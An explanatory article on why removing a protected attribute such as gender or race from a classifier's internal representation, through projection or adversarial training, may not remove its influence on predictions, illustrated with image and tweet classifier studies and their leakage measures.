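# Why removing a protected attribute from a classifier's internal representation may not remove its effect on predictions

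## What it means to remove an attribute from a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A bank might use one to separate borrowers likely to repay from those likely to default, and a hospital might use one to sort chest X-rays by disease. Most classifiers are now neural networks, which learn from labeled examples, and any pattern that connects the examples to their labels can affect the predictions. Some of these patterns involve race, gender or age. A trait that the decisions should not depend on is called a protected attribute.

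Leaving a protected attribute out of a classifier's input rarely helps. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) rejects that approach because other features, such as a first name or zip code, can predict the attribute. Engineers therefore often try to delete the attribute from the numbers the network computes internally, then test whether it is still there. Sometimes the test doesn't detect the attribute but the predictions still vary with it, so we need to understand why this happens and when the test can be trusted.

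### Encoder and head

A classifier network can be divided into an encoder and a head, as in Elazar and Goldberg (2018), *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. The encoder turns an input x into a representation h, a fixed-length list of numbers. The head turns h into a prediction, written Ŷ to distinguish it from the true label Y. Elazar and Goldberg's encoder processes a tweet word by word and outputs 300 numbers. The encoder of the chest X-ray network in Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, outputs 1,024. That network's head is a single layer that multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of disease.

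None of the 1,024 numbers is labeled with a meaning, so nobody can look up the entry for "race" and delete it. One can also choose to cut the network after any layer and call everything before the cut the encoder.

### Reading the attribute from a representation

An engineer can test whether the representation h contains a protected attribute A by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict A from h for people whose attribute she knows. A linear probe computes a weighted sum w·h + b and predicts one group if the sum is positive and the other otherwise. If the probe beats chance on people it was not trained on, the attribute is linearly readable.

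A protected attribute can usually be predicted from a classifier's internal representation. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) tested this for three current image encoders on a public collection of chest X-rays. It measured the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The most revealing encoder scored 1.00 for sex, 0.90 for age and 0.78 for race. The least revealing still scored 0.89 for sex.

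An attacker is a classifier trained after the main model is fixed, or after the removal is finished, to recover A from whatever remains. Elazar and Goldberg say that an attribute has leaked if such a classifier beats chance, and that it is guarded if nobody can train one that does. The definition is sound, but in practice researchers try only a few attackers, and the result can depend heavily on which ones they choose. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) tried to remove race from a network that classifies faces by gender. Their attacker, a small nonlinear network, still identified the correct race for 53% of the photographs, down from 62% before the removal but above the 43% that comes from always guessing the most common race. Across their datasets, they recovered much more than earlier work on the same technique had. They point out that the earlier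 attacker was a logistic regression, a linear model weaker than the network used during the removal.

### Taking the attribute out

The simplest removal is projection. Suppose a direction v in the space of representations, scaled to length one, separates the groups. The size of h's component along v is v·h, the projection score, and subtracting that component gives

h′ = h − (v·h)v.

If h = (5, 5) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the projection score is 3 + 4 = 7. Subtracting 7v gives h′ = (5 − 4.2, 5 − 5.6) = (0.8, −0.6), whose score is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. This method makes the score 0 for every input, regardless of what information the other directions contain.

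The result then depends on the choice of v. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) compare several ways to choose it in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. One uses the difference between a group's average representation and the average representation of everyone else. Another trains a linear probe to predict the attribute, projects out the direction the probe found, and repeats this on what remains until new probes fail to predict the attribute. These are methods of concept erasure, which alters representations so that an attribute can no longer be read from them while little else changes. The linear versions aim for linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor of the attribute has a lower expected loss than a constant guess.

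Adversarial training instead tries to remove A while the classifier is being trained. Engineers train the encoder and head alongside a second classifier, the adversary, which predicts A from h. The loss L is a number that grows as predictions get worse. Training adjusts the adversary to minimize L(adversary(h), A), and it adjusts the encoder and head to minimize L(head(h), Y) − λ·L(adversary(h), A). This pushes the encoder toward representations that help the head predict Y but make it hard for the adversary to predict A. The constant λ sets how much weight the adversary's loss gets. If training succeeds, the adversary does no better than chance, but another classifier trained afterward on the frozen representation may still predict A more accurately.

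### What counts as an effect on predictions

People who say that an attribute still affects a classifier's predictions may mean that someone who sees only the outputs can guess the attribute, that acceptance rates or error rates differ between groups, or that the output for a given person would change if only the attribute changed. The attribute can affect predictions in one of these senses but not in another.

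A protected attribute is easier to guess from a classifier's outputs when those outputs are more detailed. A single yes or no gives an attacker little information, but the X-ray networks of Glocker and colleagues give much more because they output a probability for each of 14 conditions.

For differences in rates there are two standard yardsticks. Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate in each group:

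P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

For a yes-or-no decision this amounts to saying that Ŷ carries no information about A. Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed as a better standard, makes the comparison only among people who deserve a yes:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

Each side is a true positive rate, the share of actual positives that the classifier identifies. The difference between the two sides is the true positive rate gap.

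Suppose that 100 people in each of two groups apply for a loan, and that 80 in the first group and 60 in the second would repay. A perfect classifier accepts exactly those people. Its true positive rate gap is zero, but it misses demographic parity by 20 percentage points. Zhao and Gordon (2019) showed in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a classifier satisfies parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. Here that difference is 0.2, so at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. A classifier can also satisfy parity and still treat one group badly. For example, the bank could accept 70 of the 80 people who would repay in the first group and 70 people drawn at random from the second, of whom about 42 would repay. Both acceptance rates are 70%, but the true positive rates are 87.5% and 70%.

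The remaining sense of "effect" concerns individuals. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, count a decision as fair to a person if it would be the same in a world where that person belonged to a different demographic group. This is probably what most people have in mind when they object to a biased classifier, but it is also the hardest of the three senses to define precisely. Sex, for example, influences torso shape, organ size, lifestyle and disease. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, ask which of these should change when one imagines a male version of a woman's X-ray, but they have no general answer.

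Petersen and colleagues also show that removing all information about group from a representation can make the treatment of individuals worse. If the sick patients in one group tend to be sicker than those in the other, the encoder must map some patients from different groups and with different severity to the same point to give both groups the same distribution of representations, and the head then assigns those patients the same risk.

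### What complete removal would guarantee

The case for editing representations rests on a theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality. Mutual information, I(h; A), measures how much knowing h reduces one's uncertainty about A, and it is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent. The inequality, in the form that Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give it, states that no computation on a variable can increase its mutual information with another. If the head computes Ŷ from h and from nothing else, then

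I(Ŷ; A) ≤ I(h; A).

The prediction Ŷ carries at most as much information about the attribute as the representation h does. If h carries none, neither does Ŷ, so the classifier satisfies demographic parity.

Making h independent of A does not guarantee equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates across groups. Elazar and Goldberg argue in an appendix that it does on their balanced data, but their proof shows only that two sums are equal and then treats the matching terms as equal. Suppose h is a single 0 or 1 that the head copies, and half of each group have a positive true label. In one group, h is 1 for 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives. In the other, it is 1 for 60% of the positives and 40% of the negatives. Then h is 1 for exactly half of each group and reveals nothing about membership, yet the true positive rates are 90% and 60%. Equalizing these rates through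 the representation requires h to be independent of A among people with the same true label, the condition Petersen and colleagues state.

### Why an effect can remain

Suppose engineers have removed an attribute and a test on h does not detect it, but the attribute still affects the predictions. Apart from sampling noise, there are three explanations.

The removal may have been incomplete and the test too weak to show it. The inequality concerns information available to an observer with unlimited computing power, whereas a probe measures what one kind of model can extract. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an intercepted, encrypted message. It contains the enemy's plans in full, since unlimited computation would decrypt it, but a reader without the key learns nothing. Decryption adds no mutual information, but it makes much of the existing information usable. Similarly, a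 network's later layers can turn a pattern that a linear probe misses into one that the prediction depends on. The inequality therefore fails for observers with limited computing power, and a linear probe that performs at chance does not establish that I(h; A) = 0. The natural check is a stronger attacker, such as the nonlinear network that Song and Shmatikov used to still recover some information about race from their gender classifier.

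Information about the attribute may also reach the prediction by a route that bypasses h. Engineers edit h at one point in the network, but some networks have skip connections, which feed an earlier layer's output directly to a later one, and some heads take extra inputs of their own. Ŷ then no longer depends on h alone, so even if the edited h contains no information about the attribute, the inequality does not limit how much Ŷ can carry. No attacker on h can detect this, however strong it is, so finding it requires tracing the inputs to the head.

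Lastly, the measure may be counting something other than a failed removal, usually a real association between the task and the attribute. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, so correct predictions contain information about sex. Petersen and colleagues simulated two groups with different rates of various diseases and guessed each patient's group from the true diagnoses alone. The guesses improved as the number of diseases increased. Any accurate classifier's outputs would allow equally good guesses, and a removal that leaves the task intact cannot prevent this. Anyone who measures how well the group can be guessed from predictions should therefore also measure how well it can be guessed from the true labels. The 90%-versus-60% example also shows a difference that wasn't caused by a failed removal, since the true positive rates differed even though h contained no information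 about the group.

### Readable information may go unused

The data-processing inequality sets only an upper limit on how much information about race the predictions can contain. If a representation contains a lot of information about race, predictions made from it can depend on race but do not have to. Glocker and colleagues give the example of a network that sorts objects by color. One set of weights may extract color from the network's features, while a different set extracts shape. A new head trained on those features would classify shape perfectly, although shape plays no part in the color decision. Glocker and colleagues compare such a probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity, but the sensitivity is perfect only if the probe is at least as flexible as the original head.

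Real networks can encode an attribute that doesn't help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe on one of these models still distinguished past from present tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of model trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with.

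In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) looked for the direction in the language model Llama-2-7B that best predicts a named person's year of birth, then swapped one person's component along it for another's. If the model used that direction, its guess at the birth decade should have moved toward the second person's. The guess barely moved, and its squared error against the second person's decade was 13.7, the same as with no swap. A direction fitted with a penalty on large weights predicted birth years less well, yet swapping along it cut the error to 7.1. Projecting out the direction that best predicts an attribute may therefore delete something the model never used and leave in place the part it does use.

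Testing whether a network uses an attribute requires an intervention and a control. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed information about grammatical relations from the language model BERT and measured its accuracy at predicting words. Repeated probing and projection removed 779 directions and lowered accuracy from 94% to 9%, but removing 779 random directions lowered it to 5%. The first drop is therefore not evidence that BERT depends on grammar, because the method damaged the representation as a whole. Projection along differences of group averages removed only 41 directions and lowered accuracy to 79%. Since removing 41 random directions left accuracy at 94%, this drop is evidence that BERT uses the grammatical information.

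## An image classifier trained to hide gender

Gender is hard to remove from an image classifier because the objects and activities in a photograph often correlate with the gender of the person in it. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers to recognize objects and activities, used an adversary to remove gender from a hidden layer, and then tested whether an attacker could guess gender from the predictions. The adversary made the attacker less accurate but left it well above chance. The networks are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current classifiers. But researchers still use the paper's measures, and the published results are detailed enough to show where much of the remaining gender information came from.

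### The classifiers and the adversary

Wang and colleagues used two collections of photographs. COCO lists which of 80 kinds of object, such as forks and skateboards, appear in each picture. imSitu labels each picture with one activity, such as cooking. The researchers kept only pictures of people, dropped "person" from the list of objects, and took each person's gender from COCO's captions and from imSitu's notes on who performs the activity. The COCO training set had 16,225 pictures of men and 6,601 of women, and the imSitu training set had 14,199 of men and 10,102 of women.

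The classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, which computes grids of features in a series of blocks, the last two called conv4 and conv5. The network averages the conv5 grid into one list of numbers, the representation h. A single linear layer then turns h into a score for each object or activity.

Wang and colleagues tried the adversary, which they call a critic, in three places. At conv5 it was a four-layer neural network, and at conv4 it was a somewhat larger one. In the third version, an extra network painted over parts of the picture, and the adversary was trained to predict gender from what was still visible. They first trained the adversary alone, so that it learned which features go with gender before it began to influence the classifier, and then trained the two together.

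### Three measures

To score the result, they trained new attackers to guess gender from labels. Dataset leakage is an attacker's accuracy when it sees only the true labels Y of a picture:

λ_D = (1/N) Σ 1[f(Y_i) = g_i].

Here N is the number of pictures, f is the attacker, g_i is the gender of the person in picture i, and the bracket counts 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. Model leakage is the accuracy of another attacker that sees only the classifier's outputs Ŷ:

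λ_M = (1/N) Σ 1[f(Ŷ_i) = g_i].

Both attackers were four-layer neural networks. They were trained and tested on equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Subtracting one leakage from the other would not be a fair comparison. A classifier that makes many mistakes blurs the connection between objects and gender, so even an unbiased one should leak less than the true labels do. Wang and colleagues therefore flipped true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the classifier. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the classifier finds. An attacker trained on the damaged labels gives the adjusted dataset leakage, λ_D(F1), and bias amplification is what the classifier leaks beyond that:

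Δ = λ_M − λ_D(F1).

Adjusting for the classifier's errors makes the measured amplification much larger. On COCO, an attacker guessed gender correctly 67.72% of the time from the true labels and 70.46% of the time from the untreated classifier's outputs, a gap of 2.74 points. But the classifier's F1 was only 53.75, and when the true labels were degraded to the same F1, the attacker's accuracy fell to 60.53%. Compared with these degraded labels, the classifier amplified leakage by 9.93 points. On imSitu, the attacker's accuracy was 68.26% from the true labels, 56.46% from the degraded labels and 76.93% from the classifier's outputs, for an amplification of 20.47 points.

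### Balanced data and the adversary

Wang and colleagues also sampled training sets in which every object and activity appeared equally often with men and with women. The true labels then leaked almost nothing about gender (53.15% on COCO and 53.99% on imSitu), but amplification still rose slightly on both datasets. They attribute this to features that the datasets don't label and that sampling therefore can't balance. For example, a dataset might show equal numbers of men and women cooking, but with unlabeled children in many of the cooking pictures. The classifier may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across all the pictures, it will then predict cooking too often for women.

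The table splits each classifier's leakage above 50% into two parts. The first is the amount that equally accurate labels with random errors would also leak. The second is the excess, which is the bias amplification. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Classifier | F1 | Model leakage | Above 50% | Expected at this F1 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, untreated | 53.75 | 70.46 | 20.46 | 10.53 | 9.93 |
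| COCO, adversary at conv5 | 52.54 | 64.92 | 14.92 | 10.35 | 4.57 |
| COCO, balanced data | 42.89 | 63.22 | 13.22 | 2.85 | 10.37 |
| COCO, balanced data and adversary | 38.98 | 54.91 | 4.91 | 2.40 | 2.51 |
| imSitu, untreated | 40.11 | 76.93 | 26.93 | 6.46 | 20.47 |
| imSitu, adversary at conv5 | 37.85 | 62.65 | 12.65 | 6.02 | 6.63 |
| imSitu, balanced data | 33.94 | 74.83 | 24.83 | 3.20 | 21.63 |
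| imSitu, balanced data and adversary | 30.37 | 57.49 | 7.49 | 2.85 | 4.64 |

The adversary worked best at conv5. On COCO, model leakage was 66.66% with the adversary at conv4 and 68.49% with the version that painted over the picture. Blacking out a rectangle around each person reduced leakage to 64.00%, about as low as with the conv5 adversary, but F1 fell to 41.81 because the rectangles also covered many of the objects. The outputs still revealed something about the gender of the people who had been blacked out. Wang and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the representation, which reduces both leakage and accuracy. Only the adversaries consistently achieved a better trade-off than noise.

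On COCO, balancing the data lowered model leakage slightly more than the adversary did, but all of that reduction came from the expected part. The adversary cut the excess by more than half and hardly changed the expected part. Balancing also lowered F1 by almost 11 points, probably because the balanced training set was only about a quarter of the original size.

The paper's results section reports these improvements as cuts in model leakage of over 53% on COCO and 67% on imSitu, but those percentages are the cuts in amplification. Model leakage above chance fell by 27% on COCO and 53% on imSitu.

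### Is 64.92% high?

After treatment, an attacker given only the COCO classifier's outputs guessed gender correctly about 65% of the time, so the treatment failed if the goal was for predictions to reveal nothing about gender. Most of this leakage comes from the task itself. Of the 14.92 percentage points above chance, equally accurate labels with random errors would leak 10.35, and the other 4.57 are excess. An attacker given the true labels guesses correctly 67.72% of the time, so a perfect object detector would reveal gender more often than the treated classifier did. A more accurate network would also tend to leak more than this one, even with no excess leakage, which is another reason not to apply these scores to current models.

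The line between the expected part and the excess is only approximate. The attacker that used the classifier's output saw raw scores, while the attacker that used the true labels saw only yes or no for each label. A raw score can show that the classifier almost detected a handbag, a clue that a plain "no" would leave out. The difference is probably larger on imSitu, where the true answer is one activity but the classifier scores more than 200. This may partly explain why amplification was twice as high on imSitu, even though the numbers of men and women are closer to equal there than in COCO.

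Real mistakes also differ from random label flips. If a classifier mistakes a fork for a knife, its output still indicates that the picture shows a meal, whereas a random flip could add a snowboard. Both problems could make an unbiased classifier appear to amplify bias.

A trained attacker may also miss information, as Wang and colleagues point out, so any measured leakage is a lower bound. Amplification is the difference between two such lower bounds, so its true value could be higher or lower than the measured one. Comparing the totals also does not show what the outputs reveal about gender among pictures with the same labels.

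### Why a check on a hidden layer can disagree

Wang and colleagues reported leakage from the outputs, not from the hidden layer where they applied the adversary. Even if an engineer had checked the treated classifier's hidden layer with a projection score or a linear probe and found no gender information, the attacker would still have predicted gender correctly from the outputs 64.92% of the time.

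If she had checked conv4, the further processing in conv5 could account for the disagreement. This explanation doesn't work for h, since only one linear layer separates h from the scores. If the scores are s = Wh + b, a linear attacker on them computes

u·s + c = (Wᵀu)·h + (u·b + c),

which is also a linear function of h. Any linear attacker on the scores is therefore a linear probe on h as well, so the best linear probe on h must do at least as well as the best linear attacker on the outputs. If a trained probe does worse, it has had too little data or poor training. A projection score is a much weaker check, since W can still read gender from the directions it leaves out.

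The attacker may also succeed because it is nonlinear. Wang and colleagues tested several attackers on the untreated COCO classifier. A linear attacker, with one layer, reached 68.82% accuracy, and attackers with two or four layers reached between 70.46% and 71.03%. The linear attacker found about nine-tenths of the above-chance leakage that the best attacker found, so nonlinearity explains little of the leakage before treatment. The amount of data mattered about as much as nonlinearity, since the four-layer attacker fell to 68.54% when it trained on a quarter of the examples. They didn't report the same comparison for the treated classifier, where the adversary may have removed linear patterns more thoroughly than nonlinear ones. If nonlinearity also added two points there, it would account for almost half of the remaining leakage above chance.

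Another difference is that the attacker reads all the outputs together. Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022), in *Men Also Do Laundry*, showed why this matters using pictures of handwritten digits. They divided the ten digits into two groups and turned some of the corner pixels white. Each of three corners was white equally often in both groups, so no single corner revealed the group. But when all three were white, the picture came from one particular group 94% of the time, and a network trained on these pictures raised this to 100% in its predictions. Measures that take one label at a time found no amplification. Real data has similar patterns. In imSitu, "unloading" and "indoors" each appear more often with men, but the combination appears more often with women, who tend to be unloading laundry or dishes.

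Weak clues to gender also become more predictive when combined. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used a linear model to predict gender from only a list of the objects in each COCO picture. The AUROC was 0.58 with 10 randomly chosen kinds of object, 0.67 with 30, and 0.75 with all 80. Skateboards and ties were among the strongest signs of a man, and hair driers and handbags among the strongest signs of a woman.

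The engineer can use this result to check her own probe. A linear model can predict gender from the true object labels, and the classifier's scores estimate those labels as a linear function of h. So if the classifier recognizes handbags and skateboards reasonably well, a linear probe on h should predict gender better than chance. If it doesn't, the most likely explanation is a faulty probe.

Meister and colleagues also reran the version of the adversary that paints over parts of pictures. Wang and colleagues had shown examples in which it covered faces and clothing, but across COCO's validation pictures, 76.8% of the pixels it removed were in the background. Because people fill a small part of most pictures, it probably still removed a larger share of the pixels showing people than of the background pixels. But the background also contains information about gender. When Meister and colleagues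 covered each person with a rectangle and trained a network to predict gender from the rest of the picture, it reached an AUROC of 0.71. They conclude that removing gender from such pictures is impossible without also removing information that the task needs.

### A probe and the predictions moving in opposite directions

In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), a separate group measured both a hidden layer and the predictions. They used small pictures of ten kinds of object, with color standing in for gender. For five of the kinds, 95% of the training pictures were in color, and for the other five, 95% were in grayscale. The test set contained every picture in both versions, so a classifier that ignored color would predict each kind equally often for color and grayscale pictures. Their bias score measures how far the predictions are from that even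 split. It is 0 for an even split and 0.5 if each kind is predicted for only one version.

A linear probe on the features could tell color from grayscale with 99.0% accuracy before adversarial training and 78.2% afterward. Over the same training, the bias score of the predictions rose from 0.074 to 0.094 with one form of the adversary and 0.101 with another, while accuracy on the task fell from 88.5% to about 84%. Wang, Qinami and colleagues found that the adversary had blurred the boundaries between kinds of object as well as the boundary between color and grayscale. Even in a network trained only on color pictures, which had no correlation to learn, a linear probe could tell color from grayscale with 82% accuracy. Some of the information the adversary was trained to remove is therefore part of how such a network ordinarily represents images.

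The method that did best trained one classifier for color pictures and one for grayscale on shared features, then added the two sets of scores, without trying to hide color. Bias fell to 0.004 and accuracy rose to 92.0%. An engineer who looked only at the probe would have chosen the adversary instead. Color is a much simpler attribute than gender, but the experiment shows that how easily an attribute can be read from a hidden layer can change independently of its effect on predictions.

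### Objections to the leakage measure

Leakage is a single number for all the labels, so it can't be used to identify which predictions are responsible or how. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) separates the effect of a person's gender on which objects a model predicts from the effect of the objects on which gender it predicts. It gives the example of an earlier COCO model that predicted both. In the training data, 70% of the people pictured with keyboards were men, and in the model's predictions 83% were. The increase came from predicting "man" too often when a keyboard was present. The model predicted keyboards too rarely for men, although the higher percentage could suggest the opposite. The classifiers in the main experiments of Wang and colleagues don't predict gender, so this confusion can't arise there. But an engineer who wanted to fix those classifiers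 still couldn't tell from leakage which objects to start with.

Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, object to measuring amplification by subtraction, because raising leakage from 0 to 0.05 then counts the same as raising it from 0.90 to 0.95. They consider it worse to introduce bias into clean data, so they divide the difference by the sum of the two values, which gives 1 in the first case and about 0.03 in the second. This is a judgment about which harm matters more, and someone concerned with the total information in the outputs could reasonably disagree.

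Tokas and colleagues also compared nine image networks on imSitu. In each network's hidden representation, they found a direction associated with gender and measured how strongly it influenced the activity predictions. They then ranked the networks by this sensitivity and by leakage amplification, and the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement. They count this against leakage amplification, since their own measure ranked the networks almost exactly as the sensitivity score did. But the mismatch is evidence of an error in leakage amplification only if the sensitivity score is correct, and that score depends on one direction per concept. Gender information can also reach the outputs along other directions, and an attacker can find it there.

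Tokas and colleagues planted a bias in a gender-balanced set of pictures with and without sinks. They marked some of the pictures with a pixel that revealed whether a sink was present. They marked more of the sink pictures that showed men and more of the other pictures that showed women, which pushes a classifier toward predicting sinks for men. The classifier learned to use the pixels, as its accuracy was 71% to 75% with them and about 55% without them. Leakage amplification was zero at every strength of the planted bias. The score may have been exactly zero every time because the attacker gave the same answer for every picture, which would be a fault in the attacker and not in the definition. Still, an engineer who relied on the score would have missed the bias.

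Leakage depends even more on the attacker when the outputs are sentences. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) discusses a version of leakage for image captions, in which an attacker guesses gender after words such as "woman" are masked. The result varies with the language model the attacker uses to process the captions.

The adversary looks less successful by other measures. Zhao and colleagues retested it by comparing how often combinations of labels occurred with each gender in the training data and in the predictions. The average shift between the two was larger with the adversary than without it, at 17.1 points against 14.5 on COCO and 38.7 against 37.5 on imSitu. This test is harder than the original, because their networks also had to predict gender, which the adversary was trained to hide. Even so, the reduction in leakage is not evidence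 that every kind of bias fell.

Zero amplification wouldn't make a classifier fair either. A model that reproduces its training labels perfectly has zero amplification, even if the labels are unjust. Wang and Russakovsky examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime, and found almost no amplification at nearly every threshold. But at every realistic threshold, the share of people wrongly classified as high risk differed greatly between two racial groups.

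### Deleting named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first scores a picture on a list of concepts that people can read, such as "a stove", and then predicts the label from those scores with one linear layer. Because each score has a name, an engineer can find "a necktie" on the list and delete it.

In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) tried this on imSitu. They used the language model GPT-3 to write almost 2,000 concepts and CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, to score them. Bias amplification was 8.68 points for an ordinary classifier trained on CLIP's features and 8.19 for the concept bottleneck, although most of the bottleneck's concepts have nothing to do with gender. These figures aren't comparable with the 20.47 points from 2018, partly because Tong and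 colleagues' attacker saw only the predicted activity, not the full list of scores.

They then used a language model to rate the concepts for gender bias, removed the 46 rated most biased and retrained the final layer. Amplification didn't fall. When they instead kept the old weights and set the same concepts to zero at test time, amplification fell by 0.3 points. They suspect that retraining let the final layer recover gender from the remaining concepts. This is plausible, because many weak concepts can together matter as much as a few strong ones. For one picture of someone frying food, 332 concepts contributed to the prediction, and the weakest 307 added up to about as much as the strongest 8. When only the strongest 25 were used, the prediction changed to "cooking".

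Keeping only the strongest concept scores for each picture reduced amplification to 7.84 points, and adding an adversary reduced it to 6.29, with accuracy 1.4 points below the ordinary classifier's. Adding an adversary to the ordinary classifier reduced amplification to 7.21 points, a cut of 17%, compared with 68% for the conv5 adversary on imSitu in 2018. One likely reason for the smaller cut is that Tong and colleagues left CLIP's image encoder unchanged, so their adversary could change only how the last layer used the features, while the 2018 adversary could change the features themselves.

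## A tweet classifier whose adversary was reduced to guessing

A protected attribute can remain in a classifier's representations even when an adversary can only guess it. Elazar and Goldberg tested this with tweet classifiers. They trained each one against an adversary until the adversary's accuracy was close to chance (50%), then trained a new attacker of the same design on the finished representations. The new attacker beat chance every time. Their networks are small by today's standards, but the weakness is in the training method, which engineers still use. In a follow-up paper, Elazar and co-authors found that the attackers for gender and age mostly failed on text from other sources.

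### The tweets and their labels

Each classifier had one of two tasks. The first was to tell positive tweets from negative ones. Elazar and Goldberg labeled these tweets by their emojis, then deleted the emojis from the text. The second was to tell whether a tweet had mentioned another user, after Elazar and Goldberg had deleted the user names.

The race labels came from a collection of 59.2 million tweets whose creators had estimated each author's race from location and wording. Elazar and Goldberg used African-American English and Standard American English as stand-ins for black and white authors, so "race" here largely means dialect and is unusually easy to predict from text. The gender and age labels covered only 436 people, with up to 1,000 tweets each. The two age groups were 18 to 34 and 35 or over.

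Every combination of task label and attribute was equally common, so guessing the attribute would be right half the time, and knowing it wouldn't help predict the task label. The encoder was an LSTM, a kind of network for processing sequences. The head and the adversary were identical small networks with one hidden layer.

### How gradient reversal works

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss changes as each weight increases, and training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Adversarial training complicates this because the encoder must raise the same loss that the adversary must lower.

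Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, solved this with a gradient-reversal layer. They wanted classifiers trained on one kind of picture, such as synthetic images, to work on another. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary, and each training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder turns a tweet into h. The head predicts the task label from h, and the reversal layer passes h unchanged to the adversary, which predicts the attribute.
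2. The head and the adversary each adjust their weights to lower their own loss.
3. The gradient of the adversary's loss travels back toward the encoder. The reversal layer multiplies it by −λ on the way.
4. The encoder adds this reversed gradient to the one from the head and adjusts its weights.

If θ stands for the encoder's weights and μ for the size of the step, the encoder's update is

θ ← θ − μ(∂L_task/∂θ − λ·∂L_adversary/∂θ).

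According to Ganin and Lempitsky, the adversary's loss measures the difference between the groups only if the adversary is as good as it can be at telling their current representations apart. But the encoder changes at every training step, and the adversary gets only one update to adjust.

### An adversary at 49% and an attacker at 56%

When the task was sentiment and the protected attribute was race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, but a new attacker trained on the same representations reached 56.0%. The table gives the attackers' accuracy for all four pairs of task and attribute. The adversaries ended within about four percentage points of 50%.

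| Task and attribute | Attacker, untreated encoder | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed much of the recoverable information about race but very little of the information about gender and age. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), a survey from the same year, warned that people might recover a hidden attribute by using more powerful models than the ones used to hide it. The attackers here recovered information without a more powerful model, using the same architecture and training tweets as the adversary.

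Attackers could recover the protected attribute even from tweets the encoder had trained on. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the other 10%. The attackers scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, but they should have scored 50% if the encoder had learned to remove the attribute from just the tweets it trained on. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker for sentiment and race reached 59.7%.

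The attacker's 56% accuracy is an average over tweets that reveal very different amounts about race. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the sentiment and race experiment ten times with different random starting points. At least nine of the ten attackers agreed on the race label for 946 tweets, and they were right about 776 of them, or 82%. "Naw im cool" was one of these tweets. Race was still fairly easy to recover from them, but the attackers' guesses were close to chance for many others.

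None of this establishes that the sentiment predictions differed by race, since the head may not have used what the attackers could read.

### Moving information instead of deleting it

The encoder is trained to make the current adversary fail, which it can do without deleting any information. Suppose s is +1 for tweets from one group and −1 for tweets from the other, and the encoder outputs h = (s, s). The adversary adds the two numbers and gets 2s, so it identifies the group every time. If the encoder then flips the sign of the second number, h becomes (s, −s). The adversary, still adding them, gets 0 for every tweet and can only guess. But a new attacker can learn to subtract the second number from the first, which gives s − (−s) = 2s and identifies the group every time.

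The adversary would also learn to subtract if the encoder then stopped changing, but the encoder keeps changing during training and may be different again by the time the adversary adjusts. Gradient reversal even rewards the encoder for pushing the adversary's accuracy below chance. If the encoder flips both signs, the adversary gets −2s and is wrong about every tweet, which raises its loss further. Anyone who reversed its answers would then know every author's group. Elazar and Goldberg therefore consider accuracy below 50% just as informative as accuracy above it.

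Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, studied this kind of chase in a model with one weight each for the encoder, the adversary and the head. With the head's weight held at zero, the other two weights circled the solution without converging. They proposed rewarding the encoder for making the adversary uncertain instead of wrong, and the weights then converged. On 1,000 German credit records, a newly trained attacker identified gender with 72.7% accuracy under this method, compared with 80.2% under the usual objective and 80% on the original data. By this test, the usual objective had removed no gender information.

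This removes the reward for overshooting, but it doesn't solve the problem in the example. When h = (s, −s), the old adversary is already as uncertain as it can be, yet the group can still be read from h.

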